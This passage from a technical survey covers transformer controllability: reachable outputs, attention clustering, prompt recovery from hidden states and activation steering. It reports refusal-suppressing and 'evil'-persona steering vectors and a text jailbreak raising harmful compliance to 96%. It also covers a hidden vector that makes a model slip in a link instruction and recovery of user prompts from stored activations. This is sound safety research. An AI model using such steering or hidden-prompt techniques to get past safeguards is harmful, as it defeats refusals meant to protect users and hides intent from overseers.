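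The output layer divides the space of hidden states into regions, one for each token that can get the highest score. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (Meyer, Michelessa et al., 2026) extends this idea to whole texts. A soft prompt of $m$ vectors with $d$ entries each is a point in a $dm$-dimensional space, and greedy decoding assigns a text of $n$ tokens to each point. For every text to be reachable with a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the space must divide into $V^n$ regions, which shrink as $n$ grows.

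A computer rounds its numbers, so the network can't distinguish points closer together than some $\varepsilon$. If the vectors stay within a radius $r$, at most $(1 + 2r/\varepsilon)^{dm}$ soft prompts are distinguishable. Some texts are therefore out of reach once

$$n > m\,\frac{d\,\ln(1 + 2r/\varepsilon)}{\ln V}$$

and beyond this length the reachable share falls by a factor of $V$ with every further token. This is the counting limit applied to vectors. It matters for random sampling too. If a text has a probability above one half, each of its tokens must be the most probable at its place, so greedy decoding would also write it. A text that greedy decoding can't reach from any prompt therefore never has a probability above one half.

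Meyer and colleagues tested the prediction on 11 models with up to about 3 billion parameters. They optimized a few vectors for each target text, as Kuratov and colleagues had done, but then let the model generate text freely and counted only exact matches as successes. In Qwen-2.5 1.5B, with one to five vectors, the success rate stayed high up to a certain target length and then dropped sharply. The length at which half the targets failed grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of vectors. The formula overestimated the growth per vector by a factor of 8 to 20 in the seven models they compared. Accounting for the actual shape of the space the vectors occupy and the unequal sizes of the regions reduced the error to a factor of 5 to 11.

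They also argue that even prompts of unlimited length can reach only finitely many texts. This requires the stronger assumption that the network can't distinguish two long prompts whose vectors have nearly the same distribution. Attention takes averages, so changing one token among a million should make little difference. But the averages are weighted, and with bounded vectors one token's weight can exceed another's by a factor of up to $e^{2\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is again the largest possible score. A single token's influence is therefore certain to be diluted only in prompts much longer than $e^{2\alpha}$ tokens. The limit doesn't apply to Qiu and colleagues' hand-built transformer, because it uses exact arithmetic and idealized attention.

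Meyer and colleagues offer an experiment as evidence for the stronger claim. They trained models to copy random strings of up to 50 tokens and found that accuracy dropped abruptly on longer ones. This result fits the theory but supports it only weakly, because the experiment tested one kind of prompt and models often fail on inputs longer than those in their training.

### Many attention layers in a row

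To see what repeated attention does, Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, treat the layers as continuous time. Each token's hidden state becomes a particle on a sphere, because normalization rescales the vectors to a standard length after each layer. In the simplest version, particle $i$ moves according to

$$\dot{x}_i = P_i\Big(\sum_j A_{ij}\,x_j\Big), \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{\beta\, x_i\cdot x_j}}{\sum_l e^{\beta\, x_i\cdot x_l}}$$

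where $P_i$ keeps only the part of the motion along the sphere's surface. A larger $\beta$ makes attention more selective. A prompt influences the flow only through the particles' starting positions.

With two tokens on a circle and $\beta = 0$, each token divides its attention equally between itself and the other. If the angle between them is $\theta$, each moves towards the other at speed $\frac{1}{2}\sin\theta$, so

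$$\dot\theta = -\sin\theta, \qquad \tan\frac{\theta(t)}{2} = e^{-t}\,\tan\frac{\theta(0)}{2}$$

Starting from 90°, the gap closes as follows:

| Time | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle between the tokens | 90° | 40° | 15° | 6° | 0.8° |

Only tokens exactly opposite each other stay apart. The number of layers in one unit of time depends on the size of each layer's update relative to the vector it changes.

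Larger groups of tokens converge for a similar reason. Suppose all the tokens lie on one side of the sphere, so that some direction $w$ has a positive inner product with each of them. The token furthest from $w$ is pulled only toward tokens at least as close to $w$ as it is, so the smallest of these inner products never decreases. Geshkovski and colleagues use this to prove that the tokens converge to a single point, eventually at an exponential rate. They also cite an earlier result that, in three or more dimensions, almost every starting arrangement converges to a single point for any $\beta$.

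The convergence can be very slow. At $\beta = 5$, two tokens 90° apart give each other only 0.7% of their attention, so they start to approach about 75 times more slowly than at $\beta = 0$. For 1,000 tokens at $\beta = 5$, the proof guarantees only that the remaining gap, measured by one minus an inner product, shrinks by a factor of $e$ in about 44 million units of time. Simulations show the tokens quickly forming several clusters, which then take a long time to merge, so a network of ordinary depth may stop long before they do. Rigollet (2025), in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, analyses these long-lived intermediate states and finds that the choice of normalization changes the speed of contraction.

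Chatbots use causal attention, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (2024) proves that if the value matrix is the identity, the tokens converge to a single cluster from almost any starting positions, whatever the query and key matrices. The first token attends only to itself, so in this model it never moves, and the others converge to its starting position. In the limit of infinite depth, the prompt's first token alone would determine the last hidden state, and a user could produce at most one final state for each entry in the vocabulary.

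If a value matrix has one positive eigenvalue larger than the rest, it pulls each token towards a line through the sphere's centre, which meets the sphere at two opposite points. *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (2026) examines the conjecture that tokens settle into two clusters when all the eigenvalues are positive and distinct. If the largest eigenvalue is negative and repeated, the tokens repel one another and spread out. *Attention Can Hold Tokens Apart* (2026) studies stable clusters that the eigenvalues alone don't explain.

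Geshkovski and colleagues found evidence of clustering in a trained network, ALBERT XLarge v2, a language model that fills in missing words. They fed it one paragraph from Wikipedia and measured the inner products between its hidden states at successive layers. More of these inner products approached 1 by the 24th and last layer, and the effect was stronger when they extended the model to 48 layers. ALBERT is an unusually favourable case, though, because it uses the same weights in every layer, as the theory assumes. It also reads text in both directions, unlike a chatbot, and one paragraph is a very small sample.

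Most transformers have different weights in each layer, several attention heads per layer and a feed-forward block after each attention step. Geshkovski and colleagues leave multiple heads and feed-forward blocks out of their analysis, although they regard feed-forward blocks as critically important in practice. These blocks can push hidden states apart again between attention steps. The tokens in the idealized flow also never meet in finite time, so a later layer could amplify the 15° gap that remains at time 2. The theorems therefore describe a tendency of attention alone and don't establish that a trained model loses the information from every prompt token except the first.

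### Choosing the weights instead of the prompt

The picture changes if someone can choose the weights layer by layer. In the two-token example, multiply the value matrix by a number $v(t)$ that may vary with depth. Then

$$\dot\theta = -v(t)\sin\theta, \qquad \tan\frac{\theta(t)}{2} = e^{-\int_0^t v(s)\,ds}\,\tan\frac{\theta(0)}{2}$$

With $v = -1$, the tokens move apart, and the gap between them grows from 15° back to 90° in two units of time. A designer can turn any gap strictly between 0° and 180° into any other in that range by choosing $v$.

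But the same weights are used for every prompt. Suppose another prompt starts with a gap of 60°. The designer's $v$ multiplies $\tan(\theta/2)$ by the same factor for both prompts, so the ratio of the two tangents stays at 1.73. No choice of $v$ can therefore both turn the 90° gap into 60° and turn the 60° gap into 90°. The two tanks that drain at the same rate have the same kind of limitation.

Control theorists call this kind of problem ensemble control, because one input drives many copies of a system from different starting points. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) describes neural network training in these terms. Each training example is one copy, the weights along the layers are the shared input, and the aim is to find an input that brings every copy close to its target. The control is open-loop, because the weights don't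 change in response to the prompt. The survey, which shares an author (Tabuada) with *Taming AI Bots*, also presents attention as a consensus algorithm, a rule by which the members of a group gradually come to agree. The clustering results and the training results thus concern the same kind of system with different inputs.

Full weight matrices can do far more than the single number $v$. *Measure-to-measure interpolation using Transformers* (2024) proves that one idealized transformer, with suitable weights that vary over depth, can take $N$ chosen arrangements of tokens to $N$ chosen targets, to within any tolerance. The arrangements may be continuous distributions over the sphere. The main condition is that, for each pair, some map of the sphere carries the input to its target. This rules out, for example, separating tokens that start at exactly the same point, because a map can't send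 one point to two places. *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers* (2026) considers training as a way out of clustering.

The interpolation theorem and controllability by prompting put the quantifiers in a different order. Write $T_W(x)$ for the final state that a transformer with weights $W$ produces from the prompt $x$:

- **Weights as the input:** for any list of prompts $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and targets $y_1, \dots, y_N$ that meets the condition, there is a $W$ such that $T_W(x_i) \approx y_i$ for every $i$.
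- **The prompt as the input:** for a given $W$ and every target $y$, there is a prompt $x$ such that $T_W(x) \approx y$.

Solving the interpolation problem and being able to reach every target by choosing a prompt are separate properties, and neither implies the other. A developer could solve the interpolation problem perfectly with weights that send all $N$ listed prompts to the same target, but a user limited to those prompts could then reach only one final state. Conversely, every target might be reachable from some prompt while the model still responds wrongly to the $N$ prompts that the developer cares about.

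## Which hidden states text can produce, and whether outputs reveal them

A user can type a very large but finite number of prompts: about $10^{4699}$ with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 1,000. In a given layer, each prompt produces one hidden state at its last position, which in a medium-sized model might be a vector of 4,096 real numbers. The states that text can produce are therefore isolated points that fill none of the volume of the 4,096-dimensional space. Activation steering can move a hidden state anywhere in this space, so it is bound to reach states that no prompt produces exactly, but an exact match may not matter for the text the model generates.

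### Different prompts, different states

Two prompts could in principle lead to the same point, because parts of a transformer discard information. Attention takes averages, for example, and different sets of vectors can have the same average. But Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that the network as a whole almost surely keeps prompts apart. Write $r(s;\theta)$ for the last-position hidden state that a model with weights $\theta$ computes from the prompt $s$. Then, for all prompts that fit in the window,

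$$s \neq s' \;\Rightarrow\; r(s;\theta) \neq r(s';\theta)$$

Mathematicians call a map injective if it sends different inputs to different outputs. If a developer draws the initial weights at random from a continuous distribution, the probability of ending up with a model that gives two different prompts the same hidden state is zero.

The proof fixes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their hidden states as a function of the weights:

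$$h(\theta) = \|r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta)\|^2$$

If the feed-forward blocks use smooth functions such as tanh or GELU, this function is real-analytic, which means that it equals its Taylor series near every point. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero. Suppose a model had just two weights, $a$ and $b$, and the two prompts led to the states $a$ and $b^2$. The states would collide only on the parabola $a = b^2$, and a point drawn at random from the plane has probability zero of landing on it. A function that isn't analytic can be zero on a larger set without being zero everywhere. For example, $\max(0, a)$ is zero for every negative $a$.

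Nikolaou and colleagues need only one choice of weights that separates the two prompts to show that $h$ is not zero everywhere. If the prompts differ in length or in their last token, they choose weights that make the last state depend only on the last token and its position. If the prompts differ only at earlier tokens, they set one attention head to attend almost entirely to the first position where they differ. Since there are finitely many pairs of prompts, the set of weights that produce a collision for at least one pair also has volume zero.

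Nikolaou and colleagues show that this result still holds after any finite number of gradient descent steps, including steps computed from small batches of data. Training could undo it by squeezing a whole region of initial weights onto the collision set, but a gradient descent step can't do that. Outside a set of volume zero, the step stretches and bends the space of weights without flattening any region. The theorem as stated doesn't cover other optimizers, such as Adam. A developer can also create collisions on purpose, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding.

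Under the strict definition of meaning, two texts share a meaning only if they produce identical output. Injectivity implies that different texts give different hidden states, and different hidden states almost surely give different logits, so no two texts share a meaning in exact arithmetic. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, stated that each output vector comes from countably many texts.

### Recovering a prompt from its hidden states

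The hidden state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position. Someone who has the hidden states of one layer can therefore work out the prompt one token at a time. They try tokens from the vocabulary at the first position until one reproduces the observed state, keep that token, and move on to the second position. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, a prompt of $T$ tokens takes at most $TV$ trials, compared with $V^T$ for a search through whole prompts.

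Nikolaou and colleagues' program, SIPIT, follows this procedure but uses gradients to try promising tokens first. They tested it on GPT-2 Small with 100 prompts of 20 tokens, a tenth of them random strings. It recovered every token, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average, compared with 65 minutes when it tried tokens in random order. The procedure also tolerates errors in the observed states, as long as each error is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates. The last state alone identifies the prompt in principle, but the researchers know of no efficient way to recover the prompt from that state. They note that a company that stores hidden states is in effect storing its users' text.

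Injectivity guarantees that two states differ but doesn't determine by how much, so they also measured distances. They compared the last-position states of 100,000 prompts taken from Wikipedia, web pages and computer code, which makes about 5 billion pairs. No pair was closer than $10^{-6}$, their threshold for a collision. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 after the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest neighbours, extended each with every token in the vocabulary, and compared the resulting states. For Gemma3-1B this gave about 343 billion pairs, again without a collision.

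Rounding the weights to 4 or 8 bits produced no collisions either. In the three models compared with full-precision versions, the smallest distance grew by a factor of 1.5 to 5, but this may only mean that the vectors got longer. The test also rounded only the weights, and hidden states could still merge if they were rounded themselves.

### Steered states almost surely match no prompt

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that steering almost surely produces a hidden state that no prompt can produce. The map from prompts to hidden states is therefore not surjective, meaning that it does not reach every point in its target space.

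Steering at one layer leaves the layers below it unchanged. For a given text, it therefore replaces the natural state $r$ at that layer by $r + \lambda v$, where $v$ is the steering vector and $\lambda$ its strength. A prompt with the natural state $r'$ matches the steered state only if

$$\lambda v = r' - r$$

Their first theorem covers a random vector, and finiteness alone is enough to see why it holds. With $N$ possible prompts, there are at most $N^2$ differences $r' - r$, and a vector drawn from a continuous distribution has probability zero of hitting any of them. (Earlier positions add no further cases, because the state at an earlier position is the last state of a shorter prompt.)

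In practice, researchers don't draw steering vectors at random. They usually collect two sets of prompts, such as requests that a model refuses and requests that it answers, and subtract the average hidden state of one set from that of the other. Such a vector depends on the model's own states, so a coincidence could be built in. If each set contains a single prompt, with states $r(a)$ and $r(b)$, the vector is $r(a) - r(b)$, and adding it to the state of $b$ gives exactly the state of $a$. Mishra and colleagues' second theorem therefore requires at least two prompts in each set. A match would then need an exact linear relation among the states of several different prompts, such as

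$$r(s') - r(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(r(a) + r(c)\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(r(b) + r(d)\big)$$

The proof finds weights for which the match fails and concludes, as in the injectivity proof, that it fails for almost all weights.

The proof also assumes that prompt lengths vary and that no position holds the same token in every prompt of a set. Mishra and colleagues consider this true of all practical sets, but chat software wraps every message in the same marker tokens, so a chat model's prompts share their first and last tokens. The proof can probably be adapted, because in its simplest case, where the state depends only on the last token, a shared ending contributes equally to both averages and cancels.

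The third theorem considers a vector chosen to make the steered state equal some prompt's state at one position. The same vector almost surely fails at the next position, because the difference between the unsteered state and the prompt's state is no longer the same. The theorem applies only when the vector is constant, since adding a different vector at each position can match another prompt's states at all of them.

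### The search for matching prompts

Mishra and colleagues looked for prompts that would produce steered hidden states in the chat versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1b. They used one vector that suppresses refusals and another that gives the model an "evil" persona, with ten test prompts for each. SIPIT recovered the original prompts from the unsteered states, but it failed at the first token on the steered states for every model and prompt.

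For the natural states, the distance to the correct token's state was about 0. The steered states were far from even the nearest token's state, and the distance plots for Llama run up to about 15. Results were similar for Qwen, Gemma and a version of Llama with its weights rounded to 4 bits, though Gemma's distances were larger because its activations are larger.

The failure at the first token is stronger evidence than most failed searches, because the first state depends on only one token and SIPIT tries every possible token. So no prompt of any length can produce the whole sequence of steered states. The search doesn't rule out a longer prompt whose last state matches one of the steered states, a possibility that only the theorems address.

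The researchers then took the nearest token at each position anyway. This usually recovered the original prompt exactly, even when the steering was strong, and the model responded to it as it would without steering. Steering had moved the states away from those of the original prompt but not towards those of another prompt.

Prompts that contain many examples of compliant answers can also stop a model from refusing, so Mishra and colleagues checked whether they lead to states similar to those produced by steering. In Llama, the distance to the steered states was smallest with no examples and grew as they added up to 64, although the model refused less often with 32 or 64. In the other models, the distance stayed roughly level or rose slightly. The experiment shows that these prompts produce the behaviour through different states than steering does. The examples themselves may not be what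 increases the distance, however, because any long prefix changes the activations that follow it, and the experiment compared these prompts with no prefix rather than with a prefix of unrelated text.

### Close states and identical text

Requiring an exact match makes the result easy to prove but limits what it means. The theorem for random vectors holds even for a vector of length $10^{-9}$. Adding such a vector almost surely moves the hidden state to a point that no prompt produces, but it would rarely change a word of the reply. Leaving the set of prompt-reachable states therefore doesn't show that steering has changed the model's behavior in a way no prompt could.

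Different hidden states often lead to the same token. Suppose the top token's logit is 2 higher than the runner-up's, and their output vectors differ by a vector of length 1. The last hidden state can then move any distance below 2 in any direction without the runner-up overtaking the top token. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that large classes of steering vectors have indistinguishable effects on behaviour.

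One of Mishra and colleagues' own experiments shows the difference between states and text. They gave Llama-3.2-1B a reply that steering had produced and asked the model to copy it. The model reproduced the reply word for word, while its hidden states still didn't match the steered ones. The steered text was reachable by prompting even though the steered states were not. (Copying a text that the user already has gives an attacker nothing new, as they note.)

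They also tried soft prompts of 1 to 15 vectors, which the theorems don't cover, and these failed to reproduce the steered replies. Kuratov and colleagues had made a 1-billion-parameter base model from the same family reproduce 512-token passages from a single vector, so the failure probably reflects the optimization method rather than a limit of the model.

Mishra and colleagues leave to future work the question of how close a prompt's hidden state can come to a steered one. A state is ε-reachable if some prompt produces a state within distance ε of it. The ε-reachable states fill balls of radius ε around the states that prompts produce, and enough of these balls can cover a region, even though the points at their centers have no volume. In 4,096 dimensions, covering a ball of radius 10ε takes at least $10^{4096}$ balls of radius ε. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are more than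 that many prompts of 872 tokens. Counting alone therefore can't rule out near matches for prompts of that length or longer, but it doesn't show that prompts cover the region, since natural hidden states may crowd into a small part of it.

### Rounding and collisions

The theorems are about hidden states as vectors of real numbers, but a computer stores each entry with limited precision. A vector of 4,096 entries with 16 bits each has $2^{65536}$ possible values, or about $10^{19728}$. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are more possible prompts of 4,199 tokens than that, so at least two of them must produce the same hidden state at the last position, whatever the weights are.

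If two prompts produce the same final-layer state at their last token, the model gives them the same probabilities for the next token. Later tokens may still differ, because the model also attends to the states at earlier positions. The counting argument doesn't imply that two prompts must share their whole sequence of states, since a longer prompt also has more states. It is therefore consistent with SIPIT's success.

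The proof that steered states match no prompt also fails under rounding, because it relies on volume, which is meaningless for a finite set of possible vectors. There are about $10^{450000}$ prompts of 100,000 tokens for each possible vector. If their states were scattered evenly, every steered state would exactly match the state from some prompt. The states that prompts produce are surely far from evenly scattered, so exact matches may still be rare or absent, but the theorems no longer rule them out. The experiment with 4-bit weights found no match among the prompts it tested. It doesn't show whether other prompts would match.

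Some prompts come close to colliding long before the count forces them to. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, prove that the last hidden states of two sequences can become arbitrarily close if one is the other with its last token repeated once more. They assume that the influence of token positions fades with distance. Averaging explains the effect. Suppose a token with value 0 comes before $n$ tokens with value 1, and the last position attends to all of them equally. The average is

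$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

which is 0.9804 for 50 repeated tokens and 0.9808 for 51. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, both round to 0.98046875, and the model can no longer tell the two sequences apart from this number.

Barbero and colleagues found that in Gemma 7B, the states for strings of repeated ones grew so close that at about 50 digits the difference between them neared the limit of machine precision. With varied digits the states also drew together, but more slowly. Inserting a comma after every third digit kept them apart. The team had seen a matching error in Gemini 1.5, which began to answer "one" at about 300 digits when asked for the last digit of a string of ones ending in a zero.

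These results are compatible with those of Nikolaou and colleagues, who found no collisions in billions of comparisons. Barbero and colleagues constructed pairs of sequences that differ as little as possible, whereas a random sample of ordinary text contains few such pairs. Near-collisions limit control, because a user can't get different replies from two prompts whose hidden states have become indistinguishable.

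### Steering as evidence about prompts

Safety researchers often use steering to test a model. If one added vector makes the model comply with harmful requests, they may conclude that its safety training is fragile. Mishra and colleagues warn that this doesn't show that a user who can only type could get the same result. The warning is sound even without the theorems, because steering requires access to the running network and its success doesn't identify a prompt that would work.

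Even if no prompt can produce a particular hidden state, a prompt may still produce the same behaviour. Mishra and colleagues summarize their result as "steered model behavior is not exhibited by any real prompt", but their proof covers only hidden states. Showing that no prompt can produce a behaviour would require an upper limit on its probability over all permitted prompts, and no theorem about exact hidden states provides one.

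Their own measurements include cases of both kinds. They tested seven chat models on 572 harmful requests and counted a reply as compliant if it contained none of a list of stock refusal phrases, which is a crude measure. A simple attack that changed only the text in the context raised Llama-3.2-1B's compliance rate from 16% to 96%, and steering raised it to 98%. On a version of Llama-3-8B that developers had trained to resist disturbances to its activations, the same text attack had a success rate of 0%, while steering reached 91%. A better text attack might also have worked on that model, so this result doesn't show that no prompt could produce the behaviour.

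Mishra and colleagues also present their result as evidence against treating steering and examples in the prompt as equivalent. It is evidence that the two methods produce different hidden states. However, Bigelow and colleagues' formula, in which both methods change the same log-odds, predicts only the probability of a fitting answer, so it can be accurate even if the two methods never produce the same hidden state.

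For studies of how models work, the main risk is that a steered network does something it would never do in ordinary use. An experiment can show that pushing the activations in some direction changes the answer, even though natural text never pushes them there. Measuring how far the steered states lie from the nearest natural ones would help judge that risk, whereas knowing only whether text can produce exactly those states doesn't. Mishra and colleagues recommend that safety benchmarks report success by prompting and success by steering separately.

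### What an outside observer can work out

SIPIT needs the hidden states, but a chatbot's user sees only text. Control theorists call a system observable if someone who knows its equations and inputs can work out its initial state from its outputs. For example, suppose a system has no input and two variables, $x_1$, which stays constant, and $x_2$, which halves at each step. If the output is $x_1$ alone, the system isn't observable, because $x_2$ never affects the output. It is observable if the output is $x_1 + x_2$, since two measurements are enough to find both variables. If the outputs are 3 and then 2, $x_2$ fell by 1 when it halved, so it started at 2 and $x_1$ is 1.

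Injectivity and observability are independent properties. A model is injective if different prompts give different hidden states, and observable if its hidden state can be determined from its outputs. Each hidden state yields one visible token, but infinitely many possible states yield the same token. A model can therefore give every prompt a different hidden state while its replies reveal nothing about which prompt it received.

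In *Observability of Latent States in Generative AI Models* (2025), the published version of the 2024 preprint, Liu, Soatto and colleagues give what they believe is the first analysis of observability for language models. They also use a weaker notion, reconstructibility, which requires an observer to work out the current state but not the initial one.

In a plain autoregressive model, the context state is the text in the window, and each new token is visible. An observer therefore knows the whole window after $C$ steps, where $C$ is the window length, so the current state is reconstructible whatever the model computes. If the observer also knows the initial text, the system is observable from the start. Someone with the weights can then rerun the network and compute every hidden state.

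The condition about the initial text is necessary. Suppose a bot writes "Hello" forever, whatever its window contains. After $C$ steps an observer knows the current window, but the output contains no information about the window's initial contents. The claim in the paper's abstract that current models are observable therefore applies to models whose whole context the user can see. Finding the activations, and not just the text, also requires knowing the weights.

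### Models with a hidden part

Observability can fail if the model passes something other than visible tokens from one step to the next. Liu and colleagues prove that some networks are neither observable nor reconstructible when they feed a vector back to themselves and the user sees only a token derived from it. For example, suppose the state is a number that halves at every step, and the program prints "A" whenever the number is between −1 and 1. Starting values of 0.3 and 0.8 both give an endless row of A's, so the output never distinguishes them. The theorem shows only that such networks exist, and other models with this kind of feedback may be observable.

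Most commercial chatbots have a simpler hidden part, the system prompt. Liu and colleagues tested one-token system prompts and three less usual variants on GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B, with greedy decoding and user prompts taken from film reviews. In one variant, the hidden part was a vector, the average of ten random tokens. The other two gave the model a hidden memory, which blended its most probable tokens either from the last step only or, with fading weight, from all earlier steps. The user didn't know how many tokens, from 1 to 20, went into the blend. The researchers then looked for the largest group of hidden settings that produced the same visible text, even after as many as 100 tokens:

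| Hidden part | Largest group, GPT-2 | Largest group, LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| One token | 35% of settings | 20% of settings |
| One vector | 70% | 15% |
| Memory of the last step | 80% | 30% |

The model with fading memory wasn't observable either. One stray token before a sentence often doesn't change the most probable reply, but a longer system prompt would probably leave more traces in the text.

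Greedy decoding also makes the observer's task harder because it shows only which token ranks first. A user who can sample many replies to the same prompt can estimate the probabilities. By the injectivity result, different hidden prompts almost surely give different probabilities, so they are distinguishable in principle. But if a token has probability 0.30 under one hidden prompt and 0.31 under another, a user needs about 23,000 samples to tell the prompts apart with a 5% risk of error either way.

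The prompt can also affect how much a language model's output reveals about its hidden state. This differs from a linear system, where the observer can subtract the effect of a known input, so the input doesn't affect observability. Liu and colleagues optimized an input vector to make GPT-2's replies differ as much as possible across 1,000 possible one-token system prompts. The largest group of system prompts that produced identical output was about 1% of the total, smaller than with any of the handwritten questions they tried. Some system prompts remained indistinguishable, and an ordinary user couldn't type such a vector.

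A hidden state that has had no visible effect so far may still have one later. Liu and colleagues constructed a hidden vector for LLaMA-2-7B. With this vector, the model's answer to one question began exactly as it would have with a harmless system prompt, but later included an instruction to visit a link. The hidden states had differed from the first token, even while the text was the same.

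## Steering hidden states with feedback

Activation steering can turn any hidden state into any other if the added vector can be any size, so reachability is trivial. The useful questions are how large the added vectors must be and what else they change. Control theory can help with both if we treat each layer as a time step, so that we have 32 chances to intervene per token in a 32-layer model.

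### The cheapest way to reach a state

Suppose the hidden state is a single number $z$, and each layer halves it before the controller adds an input $u$:

$$z(k+1) = 0.5\,z(k) + u(k)$$

The state starts at 0 and should be 1 after two layers. Effort is the sum of the squared inputs. Acting only at the second layer takes an input of 1, for an effort of 1. Acting only at the first layer takes an input of 2, because the second layer halves it, for an effort of 4. The plan with the least effort uses both layers, with inputs of 0.4 and 0.8, for an effort of 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.8.

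For a linear system $z(k+1) = Az(k) + Bu(k)$ with $T$ steps, the controllability Gramian gives the minimum effort directly:

$$W = \sum_{i=0}^{T-1} A^i B B^\top (A^\top)^i, \qquad \text{minimum cost of reaching } d \text{ from } 0 = d^\top W^{-1} d$$

In the example, $W = 1 + 0.25 = 1.25$, so the minimum sum of squared inputs is $1/1.25 = 0.8$. If each layer doubled the state, $W$ would be 5 and the minimum would be 0.2, with the larger input (0.4) now at the first layer and the smaller one (0.2) at the second. When the controller can add any vector at every layer, $B$ is the identity matrix, and spreading the input over several layers never requires a larger sum of squares than acting at the last layer alone. It requires a much smaller one in directions that the layers amplify.

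The squared length of a steering vector is only a proxy for its side effects. A short vector in a sensitive direction can change a reply more than a long one that has little effect on later layers. Experimenters therefore measure side effects separately, for instance by perplexity (how improbable the text is under another language model) or by accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

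Real layers aren't linear. Amo Alonso and Pavone argue for feedback because they think it is rarely possible to predict or certify how activations flow through these layers.

### Proportional, integral and derivative steering

A cruise control that opens the throttle in proportion to the error, the gap between the set speed and the actual speed, never quite reaches the set speed on a hill. If it did, the error would be zero and the throttle would close. Engineers fix this with an integral term, which keeps growing as long as any error remains. They often add a derivative term, which responds to how fast the error is changing.

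*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, from October 2025, applies this to language models. The usual steering vector, the difference between two sets of prompts in their average activations, is also the average error the controller wants to remove. Adding a multiple of it therefore amounts to proportional control. With $r(k)$ for this difference at layer $k$, the full PID version adds

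$$u(k) = K_p\,r(k) + K_i\,\big(r(0) + r(1) + \dots + r(k-1)\big) + K_d\,\big(r(k) - r(k-1)\big)$$

For example, suppose an error starts at 1 and each layer adds a disturbance of 0.1, so that $r(k+1) = r(k) - u(k) + 0.1$. With $K_p = 0.5$ and no other terms, the error settles at 0.2, where the correction of 0.1 balances the disturbance. With $K_i = 0.1$ as well, the error eventually goes to zero, but it first overshoots to −0.16 at layer 7.

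The derivative term is meant to damp this overshoot, and it did in the paper's tests on a randomly initialized 150-layer network and on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. But it doesn't help with every choice of gains. In the example, $K_d = 0.2$ delays the overshoot and makes it slightly larger (−0.17).

The paper's stability theorems concern the error averaged over pairs of prompts. If one prompt has an error of +1 and another −1, the average is zero although neither prompt is on target. The integral term also cancels only the part of the disturbance that the layers' linearized response can produce, and a model with a few dozen layers may have too few for that cancellation to finish.

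In the toxicity test, models continued 1,000 sentence openings from the RealToxicityPrompts dataset, and a classifier scored the continuations. For Llama-3-8B, the share classified as toxic was 5.80% without steering, 1.21% with the best competing method and 0.72% with PID. For Gemma-2-2B, the shares were 4.17%, 0.68% and 0.51%. PID's improvements over the best competing method are about as large as the variation between runs.

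### Planning through the layers

These PID controllers compute their vectors in advance from the two sets of prompts. In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, Skifstad, Yang and Chou (April 2026) object that this is effectively open-loop control, since the correction doesn't depend on the error in the current run. Their method, Activation-LQR, measures that error at every layer and accounts for how later layers will affect each correction.

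It adapts the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), which finds the inputs that minimize a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared inputs in a linear system. The calculation starts at the last layer and works backwards. In the earlier example, where each layer halves the state, suppose the state is off target by 1 with two layers to go. Removing the whole deviation at the first layer would take an input of −0.5, which is 0.25 when squared. If the final squared deviation counts nine times as much as a squared input, LQR applies −0.09 and then −0.18. The squares of these inputs add up to only 0.04, and the final deviation is 0.02. The inputs can be small because the two layers would shrink the deviation to 0.25 without any input.

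For a language model, the procedure is as follows:

1. At each layer $k$, scale the usual difference vector (desired minus undesired prompts) to a unit vector $v_k$. The feature's strength in a hidden state $z_k$ is $v_k^\top z_k$.
2. Set a target strength $\beta_k^*$ in proportion to the length of the original difference.
3. Approximate each layer by its Jacobian, the matrix of its responses to small changes, at the average desired activations.
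4. Compute the LQR gain matrices $K_k$ once, offline.
5. While the model runs, measure the feature and add

$$u_k = (\beta_k^* - v_k^\top z_k)\,K_k v_k$$

Step 4 is justified only if a layer's Jacobian is similar for different prompts. Skifstad and colleagues compared 50 Jacobians at each layer of Gemma-2-2B, scoring the overlap of their dominant directions from 0 to 1. Scores were about 0.8 in early and late layers and lower in between. With related prompts, scores in the middle layers were about 0.5.

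This is weaker evidence for linearity than it appears, because the score compares only the directions in which the Jacobians' outputs lie. Two layers that respond to completely different inputs, but send them in the same output direction, would score 1. The steering results are better evidence that the approximation is good enough to be useful. The table shows the share of toxic continuations in Skifstad and colleagues' tests, with 1,000 prompts in each of five runs:

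| Model | No steering | PID, computed in advance | PID with measured error | Activation-LQR | Perplexity, before → after LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16% | 0.86% | 0.80% | 0.18% | 8.95 → 12.26 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14% | 0.70% | 0.66% | 0.12% | 6.74 → 8.35 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26% | 3.52% | 0.60% | 0.12% | 8.30 → 9.01 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 3.72% | not tested | 0.28% | 0.22% | 8.61 → 8.83 |

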